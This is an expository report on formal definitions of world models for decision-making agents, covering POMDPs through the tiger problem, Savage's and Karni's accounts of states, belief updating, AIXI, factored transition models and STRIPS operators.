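# Formal definitions of world models for decision-making agents: states, variables, actions and valuation functions

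## What a world model is and what it is made of

A world model is a structure from which an agent, or someone studying the agent, can work out what the agent's environment is like or how it responds to actions. It may be a table of probabilities, a set of equations, a simulator or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. An agent can use it to compare courses of action before taking any. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living organisms carry working models of this kind. Today the term is used mostly in artificial intelligence, particularly in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. Decision theory, automated planning and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason) rely on similar structures, sometimes under other names.

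The definitions in these fields differ, but they draw on the same parts. States are the mutually exclusive ways the modelled world can be at a given time, and variables describe them. Actions change which state the world is in, a transition function gives the probability of each change, and a valuation function scores how good the results are.

### Agent, environment, history and policy

The vocabulary is easiest to learn from a small example. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a large reward. The agent can open either door, or take a small penalty to listen first. When it listens, it sometimes hears the tiger behind the wrong door.

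An agent is whatever chooses the actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations from, which here means the doors, the tiger, the reward and the acoustics. An action is one of the options open to the agent at a given step. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment, here a growl that seems to come from the left or the right. The puzzle is difficult because the agent does not observe the tiger's position directly.

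The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where o is an observation, a is an action and the subscript is the time step. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history that can arise. "Listen until two growls in a row come from the same side, then open the other door and start again" is a policy, whether or not it is a good one. An agent that always sees the state of its environment can often use a simpler rule that gives one action for each state.

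Most formal definitions of a world model use conditional probabilities. The probability of x given y, written P(x | y), is P(x and y) divided by P(y). Suppose the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and the agent listens. The probability that the tiger is on the left and the growl seems to come from the left is 0.425. The probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, so the probability that the growl seems to come from the left, given that the tiger is there, is 0.425/0.5, or 0.85. Actions also appear to the right of the bar, but the definition doesn't require a probability that the agent will listen. P(growl | tiger's side, action) is a family of distributions, one for each action the agent might take.

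### Models as a means of answering questions

Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) gives a definition that still works as a starting point. An object A\* is a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A\* to answer the questions B cares about regarding A. When A is the world, the questions are experiments, and A\* is a good model if its answers agree, on the whole, with what the experiments would show.

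This relation has three members: the model, the thing modeled and the observer. Minsky argued that the observer is necessary because without one the definition becomes circular or relies on vague talk of "essential features". A railway map is good for finding out where to change trains but poor for measuring distances, so its quality depends on who is using it and what they want to know. The observer need not be the agent. An engineer who inspects a robot's memory to find out where the furniture stands is using part of the robot as a model of the room.

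To use A\* as a model, the observer has to encode each question in a form that A\* can accept and then decode the result. Minsky expected that an intelligent machine would have no clear boundary between the part that holds the knowledge and the part that does the encoding and decoding, because some of the knowledge goes into those steps. With a sophisticated enough decoder, an observer could use almost any object to answer questions about almost any other, so the definition would count that object as a model even though the decoder does the modelling.

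Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a program that predicts the next position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table of every possible sequence. They think it is unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. By Minsky's standard, the table is an excellent model, at least for an observer who asks only about the next position. Anyone who agrees with Li and colleagues needs a definition that depends on how a program produces its answers.

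### Structural correspondence

One such definition asks that the model share some of the world's structure. Let φ be a description: it assigns to each complete condition w of the world a state φ(w) of the model, and usually discards most of the detail. There are then two ways to arrive at a description of the next moment. One can let the world run under some action a and describe the result, or one can describe the world first and run the model under the same action. The model corresponds to the world if both routes end in the same place:

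φ(next condition of the world after w and a) = next state of the model after φ(w) and a

Mathematicians call a diagram with this property commutative. If φ loses no information, the world and the model are isomorphic, meaning their structures match element for element. If φ merges many conditions into one state and the equation still holds, φ is a homomorphism. If outcomes are random, the two routes must give the same probabilities.

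In the two-door example, φ might keep the side the tiger is on and drop its weight, its breathing and the colour of the doors. Listening does not move the tiger, so both routes lead from "left" to "left". A φ that kept only the fact that both doors are shut would fail, because it would map rooms with the tiger behind the left door and rooms with the reward there to the same state. A rule for that state could at best give the probability of each outcome of opening the left door.

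The agent-foundations page *World model* sets aside isomorphism because an agent typically could not hold a perfect representation of the world it lives in. It describes homomorphism as usually too strict as well. A useful definition would probably include an error parameter, according to the page. This could be a number ε > 0, or a partial ordering of models if some of their errors cannot be ranked against each other.

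Li and colleagues also use a commutative diagram, but theirs does not involve time. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner by camera. One route through the diagram goes directly from the living room to the robot's position on a floor plan. The other goes from the living room to the camera image, then to the activity inside the network, and then to the floor plan. If both routes give the same position, the network contains a model of the robot's position. The last step must use a simple function, such as a linear one, so that the decoder cannot compute the position itself. The diagram shows whether the network represents the present state, but not whether it can predict the next one.

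### The parts, and the tiger problem in full

Kaelbling and colleagues combine the parts into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard formal framework for an agent that cannot see everything.

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | The ways the world can be | Tiger on the left; tiger on the right |
| Actions, A | The agent's options | Listen; open the left door; open the right door |
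| Transition function, T(s, a, s′) | Probability of ending in s′ after action a in state s | Listening changes nothing; after either door opens, the tiger lands behind a random door, 0.5 each |
| Observation function, O(s′, a, o) | Probability of observing o after action a has led to s′ | After listening, a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85, from the wrong side with 0.15; after opening a door, either growl with 0.5 |
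| Reward function, R(s, a) | Expected immediate reward for action a in state s | −1 for listening; +10 for the safe door; −100 for the tiger's door |

The transition function takes only the current state and action as inputs. This assumes the Markov property, which means that adding earlier states as inputs would not change the probabilities.

The table has no variables because Kaelbling and colleagues list the states one by one, which they name as a weakness of their methods. Listing the states loses nothing in the tiger problem, because its only variable, the tiger's side, has two values. But ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 combinations, and a list is then a poor way to write down a model.

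Versions of the frame differ in what the observation depends on, so two correct models of the same problem can have different states. In Zhu's version, the observation depends only on the state. The tiger problem does not fit this version as it stands, because when the tiger is on the left, the growl is informative after the agent listens but meaningless after it opens a door. The problem does fit if the state also records the agent's last action.

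The reward function specifies how good what happens is, while the other parts describe what happens. Zhu gives each environment its own transition and observation probabilities and each task its own reward function, and says the agent should be able to reuse what it knows about the world from one task to another. For example, if the agent at the doors were a zookeeper looking for a lost tiger, only the reward function, in the last row of the table, would have to change.

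### Two senses of "valuation"

In modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, a model consists of a set of possible worlds, a relation between the worlds, and a valuation, which gives each proposition a truth value in each world rather than a score. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) illustrates this with a car at a red light. At the next step the car may still be waiting, may be driving off on green, or may be driving through on red. The valuation makes "the light is red" true when the car waits and when it runs the light, and "the car moves" true when it drives off on green and when it runs the light. In Sulc's example, the judgement that running the light is bad comes from the relation between worlds, which shows how far the rules permit each next situation, and not from the valuation. Sulc also allows truth values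 between 0 and 1, but these measure degrees of truth, not merit.

From here on, "valuation" has only its decision-making sense, a score for how good a state, outcome or history is. Logicians also use the word for a choice of one value for every variable, which this report calls an assignment. "Tiger's side = left" is an assignment, while the score of −100 for opening the tiger's door belongs to a valuation function. Valuation functions include reward functions, which score single steps; value functions, which give the expected total of future rewards from a state; and utility functions, which score outcomes so that the expected score ranks the agent's options.

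### What current definitions include

Definitions of a world model include different subsets of these parts. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses only the transition function. It defines a world model as any approximation of the true transition probabilities whose error never exceeds some bound ε. The definition doesn't include observations because the paper assumes that the agent sees the state, and the paper's environment has no rewards. A smaller ε makes the definition stricter. With ε = 1, any guess would qualify, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

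The usual definition in reinforcement learning is larger. *OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives it as three conditional distributions: the next state given the present state and action, the observation given the state, and the reward given the state and action. An agent with all three can simulate whole episodes, including rewards, without acting in the environment.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, start from the interface, which consists of the probabilities of outcome sequences given action sequences and includes no states. A world model is an auxiliary process, a sequence of states that generates the interface. The present outcome must depend on the past only through the present state and action, and later actions must not affect earlier states. Any process that meets these two conditions counts, even one whose state is the entire history so far. The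 states need not match anything real. This suits Rosas and colleagues, who want economical virtual environments for testing AI agents before deployment, because such an environment works if the agent inside it cannot distinguish it from the real one.

| Definition | A world model consists of | Effects of actions | Observations | Rewards | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | An approximate transition function | Yes | No | No | Error of at most ε |
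| Usual triple, after Zeng and colleagues | Transition, observation and reward distributions | Yes | Yes | Yes | None stated in the formula |
| Li and colleagues | A representation of the state inside a network | No | Only as the network's input | No | Agreement with a direct description of the world, through simple functions |
| Rosas and colleagues | Auxiliary states that generate an interface | Yes | Yes | Only as part of the outcomes | Reproduces the interface |

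The tiger problem shows how much these definitions differ. Under the first, an agent has a world model once it knows that listening leaves the tiger in place and that opening a door places it at random again. Such an agent may not know that growls indicate the correct door 85% of the time, and without that it cannot decide whether listening is worth the penalty. The diagram of Li and colleagues, by contrast, is too strict here. Growls do not determine where the tiger is, so a network whose only input is growls cannot represent the tiger's side exactly, although it can represent the evidence so far.

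Surveys published in 2026 find no agreed definition of "world model". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 400 works and reports that the term's technical meaning varies considerably between fields. A computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its video frames look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher judges it by whether it improves performance on a task, so their results cannot be compared. Minsky's definition at least explains this difference, since the two researchers are observers with different questions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a narrow usage, which refers to a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, from a broad one, which covers general-purpose simulators that can support causal and counterfactual reasoning.

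Other disagreements concern what to exclude. The Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, also finds no consensus and proposes defining a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources. Zeng and colleagues exclude systems for code generation and web search because these typically lack multimodal input and do not involve understanding the physical world. Chu and colleagues count software and the web as one of four kinds of world that a model may capture. Zhu, who calls the concept loosely defined, accepts any learned representation of an environment's structure, condition or changes, provided it helps someone understand the environment, predict it or choose what to do. This definition is broad, but it excludes the tiger problem's table of probabilities, which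 Kaelbling and colleagues wrote down rather than learned.

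## What counts as a state

Most definitions of a world model include states but don't specify how much a state must contain. In the two-door problem, the state clearly includes which side the tiger is on. It is less clear whether the state should also record that the next growl will come from the wrong side.

In decision theory, a state is a complete description of everything that bears on the agent's choice and lies outside its control, so it includes whether the next growl will mislead the agent. Reinforcement learning instead defines a state as a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the future, and leaves the next growl to chance.

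### Savage's framework

The first idea has its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics*, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage (1972), in the revised edition, takes the world to be whatever object a person is concerned about. A state is a description of that object "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". One state is the true one, and the person does not know which. The framework has four parts:

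- a set S of states;
- a set X of consequences, which can be anything that may happen to the person;
- acts, each of which is a function f from S to X, so that f(s) is the consequence of the act if s is the true state;
- a preference order over the acts.

In Savage's example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
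|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, the rows are acts and the cells are consequences. If two rows have the same entry in every column, Savage counts them as one act.

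Savage proved that preferences which satisfy seven postulates determine both a probability P over sets of states and a utility u over consequences. One postulate requires the person to rank all acts in a consistent order. Another requires that where two acts have the same consequences, the shared part makes no difference to which act the person prefers. Given all seven, the person prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. For an act with finitely many possible consequences x, this is

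EU(f) = Σ_x P(the states in which f leads to x) · u(x)

Savage's theorem derives the probabilities from a person's preferences alone, so P measures that person's confidence. Another reasonable person may have a different P.

The omelette example has too few states for Savage's theorem to apply. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, point out that the cook's preferences over these acts constrain his probabilities and utilities but do not determine them. Suppose the cook chooses the saucer over the bowl. If losing the omelette is a hundred times as bad as washing a saucer, this choice makes sense whenever the probability of a rotten egg is above 1%. If losing it is only twice as bad, the probability must be above 50%. We can't tell from the choice whether the cook thinks the egg is likely to be rotten or cares a lot about losing the omelette.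 Savage's theorem therefore needs a much richer set of states, which the person can divide into events as improbable as desired. Long sequences of coin tosses would provide such events, if the cook also ranked bets on them.

### How complete a description has to be

A cook may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, and then the first row of the table is wrong. Savage's remedy is to include the answer to that question in each state. The egg is either good or rotten, and a rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelette, so there are four states. Each state again determines the consequence of every act. Savage thought this solution worked in general.

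Savage handles later decisions similarly, by including them in the acts. "Break it into the bowl" becomes "break it into the bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". An act is therefore a whole policy, chosen once, and the theory makes no formal reference to time.

This is enough to put the two-door problem into Savage's form. Suppose the agent may listen at most once, must then open a door, and the game ends there. Each of the four states specifies the tiger's side and whether a growl would come from the correct side if the agent listened. The two states with an accurate growl have probability 0.425 each, and the two with a misleading growl have probability 0.075 each. The act "listen, then open the door away from the growl" is worth −1 + 10 = 9 if the growl is accurate and −1 − 100 = −101 if it is misleading, so its expected value is −7.5. Opening a door without listening has an expected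 value of −45. The state already includes the result of every relevant chance event, even a growl that the agent may never hear, so nothing random happens once the state is given.

Savage's proof also has a requirement that is harder to accept, that every consequence has a constant act, meaning an act that produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu observe that in the omelette example, some act would have to make a good six-egg omelette from five good eggs and a rotten one. The cook would also have to rank this impossible act against the real options. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of different value are enough if the theory only covers acts with finitely many consequences. That includes any practical choice, so the objection counts against Savage's proof more than against the idea of a state. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns both probability and value to propositions,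 avoids constant acts altogether.

### Karni's reversal

Savage takes the states as given and defines acts from them. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, instead defines states from actions and consequences. His primitives are a set A of basic actions, which someone could carry out, and a set C of consequences, which people could observe and agree on. A state is a function from A to C that gives the consequence each action would have.

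For the omelette, the basic actions are to inspect the egg in the bowl, to inspect it in the saucer, and to throw it away without inspecting it. Karni counts five observable consequences, so there are 5³ = 125 functions from actions to consequences. Most are impossible. For example, breaking the egg into the bowl cannot produce a dirty saucer. Each inspection has two possible results and throwing the egg away has one, which leaves 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 states.

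| Basic action | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect in the bowl | Six-egg omelette | Six-egg omelette | No omelette | No omelette |
| Inspect in the saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer | Five-egg omelette, saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer | Five-egg omelette, saucer |
| Throw away | Five-egg omelette | Five-egg omelette | Five-egg omelette | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's "good" is s₁ and his "rotten" is s₄. In s₂ and s₃ the two inspections would disagree, which can happen only if inspection sometimes errs. A cook who trusts both methods completely gives s₂ and s₃ probability zero, leaving Savage's two states. Savage assumes perfect inspection without saying so. Karni treats that assumption as a belief of the cook's, which the cook can give up without any change to the model. Karni's construction also shows how a state space grows when someone discovers a new action or consequence.

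Karni acknowledges that nobody can ever observe one of his states in full. A patient who has surgery at one hospital cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at another. The result of the chosen action narrows the possibilities to the states consistent with that result, but the results the other actions would have had remain unknown.

Karni elaborates an approach that Peter Fishburn and others had described earlier, and applies it to a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a 1971 letter. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he can bet $100 either on her survival or on a coin landing heads. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's method, this preference would imply that he thinks she is more likely to live than the coin is to land heads.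 The method goes wrong because her death is both a state, which the husband does not control, and a consequence, which he suffers. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious. He replied that he could imagine the lady dying medically and yet being "restored in good health to her husband".

For Karni, a state records only what would happen with the operation and without it. The husband can then imagine a third treatment that is certain to save her, and consider how he would bet if she received it. Since she would survive either way, $100 would be worth the same to him whichever bet he won, and his choice would again reflect his beliefs. But if the imaginary treatment replaces the operation, nobody can find out whether the operation would have succeeded, so nobody can settle the bet. Karni concedes this problem, which weakens his case because he had asked that states be observable so that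 bets on them could be settled.

Observability has another drawback, shown in the bottom rows of the two tables. Savage distinguishes throwing away a good egg from throwing away a rotten one, but Karni does not, because nobody looks inside the discarded egg. Karni's table, unlike Savage's, therefore cannot express the preference of a cook who minds wasting good food, even unknowingly.

### Small worlds and the grand world

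A state must describe everything relevant to the purpose at hand, so different purposes can use worlds of different sizes. Savage's examples of things a person might be uncertain about range from a single egg to the entire history of the universe. A dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen needs two states, each of which merges 2,048 states of the larger world. The smaller world ignores distinctions between the larger world's states but still covers all of them.

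Savage held that using the larger world does no harm in principle but would take too much work. Because an act is a complete policy, a person in the grand world would have to choose a single policy for the whole of life, taking every possible state into account. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since no one could come close to doing it. Even a picnic or a game of chess is too complex for us to plan this way. He summed up the principle in the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasted it with the advice to cross bridges when one comes to them. In practice, he thought, people isolate a problem small enough to examine thoroughly and apply the first proverb to it. He could not formulate rules for isolating such problems and suspected that it depended on judgement and experience.

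A badly chosen small world can distort the probabilities inferred from a person's choices. Savage imagines Jones, who is deciding whether to buy a convertible. "Owning the convertible" is a definite consequence in Jones's small world, but in the grand world its value is uncertain because it depends on such things as whether he will get his long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose he thinks the holiday is as likely as not, and the car is worth 3 units to him if he goes and 1 if he stays at home. If the car is the prize in a bet, a bet on the holiday is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 units to him, and a bet against it is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An observer who assumes that the prize has a fixed value will infer that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75 rather than 0.5. Aumann's example of the husband has the same structure, with his wife's survival in place of the holiday.

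Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all his postulates, and a microcosm if its probabilities also match those of the grand world. They match when the difference in value between the prizes does not depend on the events the person bets on. Lottery numbers meet this condition, since for most people they affect nothing except the lottery. In general, however, the condition refers to the grand world, which the small world was meant to replace. Savage thought it unlikely that anyone would be misled by a pseudo-microcosm, but saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution.

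Binmore (2017) says in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that economists have often applied the theory without this caution. He takes Savage's phrase "utterly ridiculous" to cover any use of the theory outside a small world. Savage's remark was about planning a whole life at once, though his reasons support the wider reading. Binmore's main point is that the postulates only require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, and consistent beliefs can be wildly inaccurate. On his account of Savage, a person arrives at her probabilities by imagining each body of evidence that might turn up, asking what she would then believe, and adjusting the answers until they fit together. She can do this only if she can list the possible evidence in advance, and scientists cannot, since they don't know what theories will seem reasonable in the future. Binmore concludes that rational learning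 must involve more than updating probabilities. He exempts games, which he regards as small worlds almost by definition, and the two-door problem would be exempt for the same reason.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that the person analysing a problem constructs the small world, along with the probabilities and utilities, rather than finding it ready-made. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the real problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy may or may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. If Shafer is right, a list of states is a premise of the analysis, and a critic can attack it like any other.

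### States as summaries of the past

An agent that acts repeatedly can use a state that changes as it acts. The simplest formal version is a controlled Markov process. It has states S, actions A and transition probabilities T, which satisfy

P(s_{t+1} | s_0, a_0, …, s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) = T(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The first equality is the Markov property, and it determines what a state must contain. The position of a thrown ball is not enough to predict its path, because two balls at the same point may be moving in opposite directions. Adding velocity makes the prediction much better, and past positions then add no information if nothing else affects the ball's motion.

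A controlled Markov process has no valuation function. Adding a reward function R makes it a Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto write as ⟨S, A, T, R⟩ in *Partial Observability*. The agent sees the state in an MDP. Adding observations and an observation function to an MDP makes it a POMDP, like the two-door problem.

These states contain less than Savage's. In his framework the state and the act together determine the consequence, whereas here the state and the action determine only probabilities. A model of this kind can be converted into Savage's by moving every chance event into the state, as in the version of the two-door problem where the agent can listen only once. If the agent can listen any number of times, a Savage state would have to include the accuracy of infinitely many possible growls, while the Markov state still has only two values, left and right.

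When the agent cannot see the state, its latest observation is usually a poor substitute. A growl from the left should lead the agent to a different conclusion after three growls from the left than after three from the right. In general, the agent has to choose its actions based on the whole history, as *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains. A belief state compresses that history.

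### Updating a belief

A belief state b gives each state s the probability b(s) that s is the present state, given the history. After each action a and observation o, the agent computes a new belief from the old one in two steps, which Zhu calls prediction and update. The prediction step applies the transition function:

b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The update step weights each state by how well it accounts for the observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

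b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Σ_{s″} O(s″, a, o) b̄(s″)

In the two-door problem the agent begins with b(left) = 0.5. It listens and hears a growl from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. The update step gives

b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

The agent listens again and hears a second growl from the left. Now the old belief is 0.85, and

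b′(left) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second growl had come from the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5.

| Growls so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.5 | −45 |
| Left, right, left | 0.85 | −6.5 |

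After one growl the agent is fairly confident, but opening a door is still not worth the risk, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward. The table also shows different histories leading to the same belief. While the agent only listens, its belief depends only on the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right. Ten growls can form 1,024 sequences, which lead to only 11 different beliefs.

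The belief is a sufficient statistic, which here means that an agent acting on its belief can do as well as one that remembers everything. This holds only if the states, transition probabilities and observation probabilities used to update the belief are correct.

### Beliefs as a Markov state space

The belief b satisfies the Markov property because the probabilities of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action. The agent can calculate the probability of each observation from b and the action, and each observation then leads to exactly one new belief. If the agent's belief is 0.85 and it listens, it will hear another growl from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and its belief will rise to 0.97. It will hear a growl from the right with probability 0.255, and its belief will fall back to 0.5. The expected reward for an action is the average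 of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by b(s).

Every POMDP therefore contains an MDP whose states are beliefs, usually called the belief MDP. As *Quantum POMDPs* (2014) points out, the agent always knows its own belief, so this process is fully observable even though the environment is not. The word "state" can now refer either to a state of the environment, such as the tiger's side, or to a state of the agent's information about it, such as a belief of 0.85.

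Summaries other than beliefs can also work. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a general condition. The agent must be able to update the summary from its previous value, the last action and the new observation, and the summary must give the same probabilities for the present state as the complete history does. The complete history trivially meets this condition. In the two-door problem, the difference between the two growl counts, a single whole number, also meets it if the agent resets the difference to zero whenever it opens a door.

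The drawback of the belief MDP is its size. Even with only two hidden states, the agent's belief can be any probability from 0 to 1. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), solving the problem exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is finite, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. With an infinite number of steps it is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case. Practical methods approximate the solution. One of them, QMDP, chooses actions as if the agent will see the state from the next step onwards. This makes planning fast but gives the agent no reason to plan a long investigation.

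### A clock the agent cannot see

A hidden clock is a hard case for both ideas of a state, because it changes by itself and the agent never observes it. The examples below are three such clocks in the two-door problem.

Suppose a clock hangs on a wall behind the agent and affects nothing. Karni's construction leaves it out automatically. The world may have many kinds of background conditions, but two of them count as one state if each basic action has the same consequence under both. A Markov model can also leave the clock out, since the model predicts just as well from the tiger's side alone. Both approaches allow the clock to be included, which would make the model larger than necessary but still correct.

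The second clock is a timer that makes the tiger walk to the other door after every second step. The agent knows about the timer but not where in its two-step cycle it started. In Savage's framework, the state needs one more entry, the timer's starting position, which determines all its later positions. A Savage state already describes every moment, so the passage of time causes no difficulty.

The timer matters more in a Markov model. Suppose a designer keeps only the states "left" and "right" and fills in correct average probabilities. The timer has an even chance of acting after any given step, so the tiger is equally likely to stay or cross. The prediction step then returns the belief to 0.5 before every new action, whatever the agent has heard, so an agent with this model would conclude that listening is useless.

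If the state records both the tiger's side and the timer's position, there are four states. Over five steps the tiger must follow one of four patterns, equally likely at first: LLRRL, LRRLL, RRLLR or RLLRR. If the agent listens four times and hears left, left, right, right, the probability of that sequence is 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.522 under the first pattern. It is 0.85² × 0.15² ≈ 0.016 under each of the second and fourth, which match it in two places, and 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.0005 under the third. The tiger is on the left at the fifth step in the first two patterns, so the probability that it will be there is about 0.538/0.555, or 0.97. The agent can infer both the tiger's side and the phase of the unseen timer from the same growls that are worthless in the two-state model. The smaller model's transition probabilities were right on average, but its states left out the timer's position.

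As Zhu notes, the length of the history encodes the time, so the agent does not need a clock to know how many steps have passed. If the agent keeps only a belief about which side the tiger is on, it loses that count along with the rest of the history.

The third clock doesn't move anything, but the reward behind the safe door is medicine for a distant patient, and the medicine is useless after noon. The agent never learns what happens to the patient. Savage would include the hour in the state, since he explicitly allows the well-being of others among the consequences. A POMDP must include it too, because its reward function takes the state as input. But a state that only has to predict the agent's observations can omit the hour without losing accuracy. A summary of the past can therefore be sufficient for prediction and still leave out information that the valuation function needs.

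### Models with no state beyond the history

In the first and third cases, someone had to decide whether the clock belonged in the state. In the second, an agent could not have represented a timer if its designer had never thought of one. A more radical approach avoids choosing states by using the history itself as the state. The model is then a probability distribution P(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) for every history and action. The Markov property holds automatically, since the next history is the old one with an action and an observation added.

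Marcus Hutter took this approach to its limit in AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that he introduced in 2000. AIXI has no list of states. It treats every computer program that takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output as a possible environment. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. AIXI discards the programs that do not reproduce its history, uses the weights of the rest to predict the results of each course of action, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon.

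This approach is more general because the candidates already include a program that simulates the tiger and its timer, along with programs for any other mechanism a computer could simulate. Nobody has to think of the timer beforehand. The programs may have internal memory that works like a hidden state, but the agent's definition does not specify what that memory represents.

The two-door problem, with three actions and two observations, has 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible histories after ten steps. An agent that treats each history as a state never meets the same state twice, so it can learn from experience only if it has some other way to judge which histories are alike. AIXI's preference for short programs provides one, but program length depends on the programming language, so choosing a language partly replaces choosing the states. No computer can calculate AIXI's weights exactly, because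 no general method can determine which programs will eventually reproduce the history and which will run forever without doing so.

A history also contains only what has reached the agent. AIXI receives its reward as part of its input at each step and has no valuation function over conditions of the world. If its designer wanted it to deliver the medicine before noon, someone would have to observe the patient and send the reward.

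## Describing states by variables

A variable takes one value in each state. In a model with variables X_1, …, X_n, a state is an assignment of a value to each variable. An agent can use these values to compare states, which are alike to the extent that their values agree.

A transition function that treats the 1,024 states of ten two-valued variables as a plain list needs a probability for every pair of present and next states, or 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 probabilities per action. Now suppose that each variable's next value depends on the present values of only two variables, called its parents, and that the variables change independently of one another given the present state. The transition function is then a product with one term per variable:

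P(s′ | s, a) = P(x′_1 | parents of X_1, a) × … × P(x′_10 | parents of X_10, a)

For each variable, the model stores the probability that it will be true given each combination of its parents' values. Two parents have four combinations, so ten variables with two parents each need 40 numbers. With n variables and at most k parents each, the model needs at most n·2^k numbers instead of 2^(2n).

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail. The robot's location and the tidiness of the lab have five values each, and four more variables have two each, which makes 400 states. A full table for moving counterclockwise has 160,000 entries, while the factored version has 66. Boutilier and colleagues call this case extreme because the six variables do not affect one another at all.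 If the robot also delivers any coffee it is carrying whenever it reaches the office, the variables interact and the factored version grows to 118 entries.

### Operators with preconditions and effects

A small domain adapted from *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) is enough to compare the main formalisms. A person is inside a house with a locked door, and the key hangs on a hook. The person wants to be outside with the key. Three yes-or-no variables, Inside, HasKey and Locked, give eight states.

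| Operator | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get key | Inside, not HasKey | HasKey | – |
| Unlock | HasKey, Locked | – | Locked |
| Leave | Inside, not Locked | – | Inside |

This way of describing actions comes from STRIPS, a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) set it out in a technical note, *STRIPS*, which preceded their better-known paper of the same name (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). To apply an operator, the program checks the preconditions, deletes the facts that become false, adds the facts that become true and keeps everything else. In this example, it would find the plan "get key, unlock, leave".

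In Aiello and Georgievski's own version, the only precondition for leaving is being inside. Their operators therefore also allow a shorter plan, in which the person takes the key and walks through the locked door. The planner cannot detect the mistake because it relies only on the operators.

The rule of keeping everything else unchanged was a response to the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two logical formulas, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. The formulas imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they do not rule out that the move changed its colour. One solution is to add a "frame axiom" for each action and each property it leaves unchanged. The house needs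 six, because each of its three actions leaves two variables unchanged. A domain with 100 actions and 1,000 properties could need almost 100,000.

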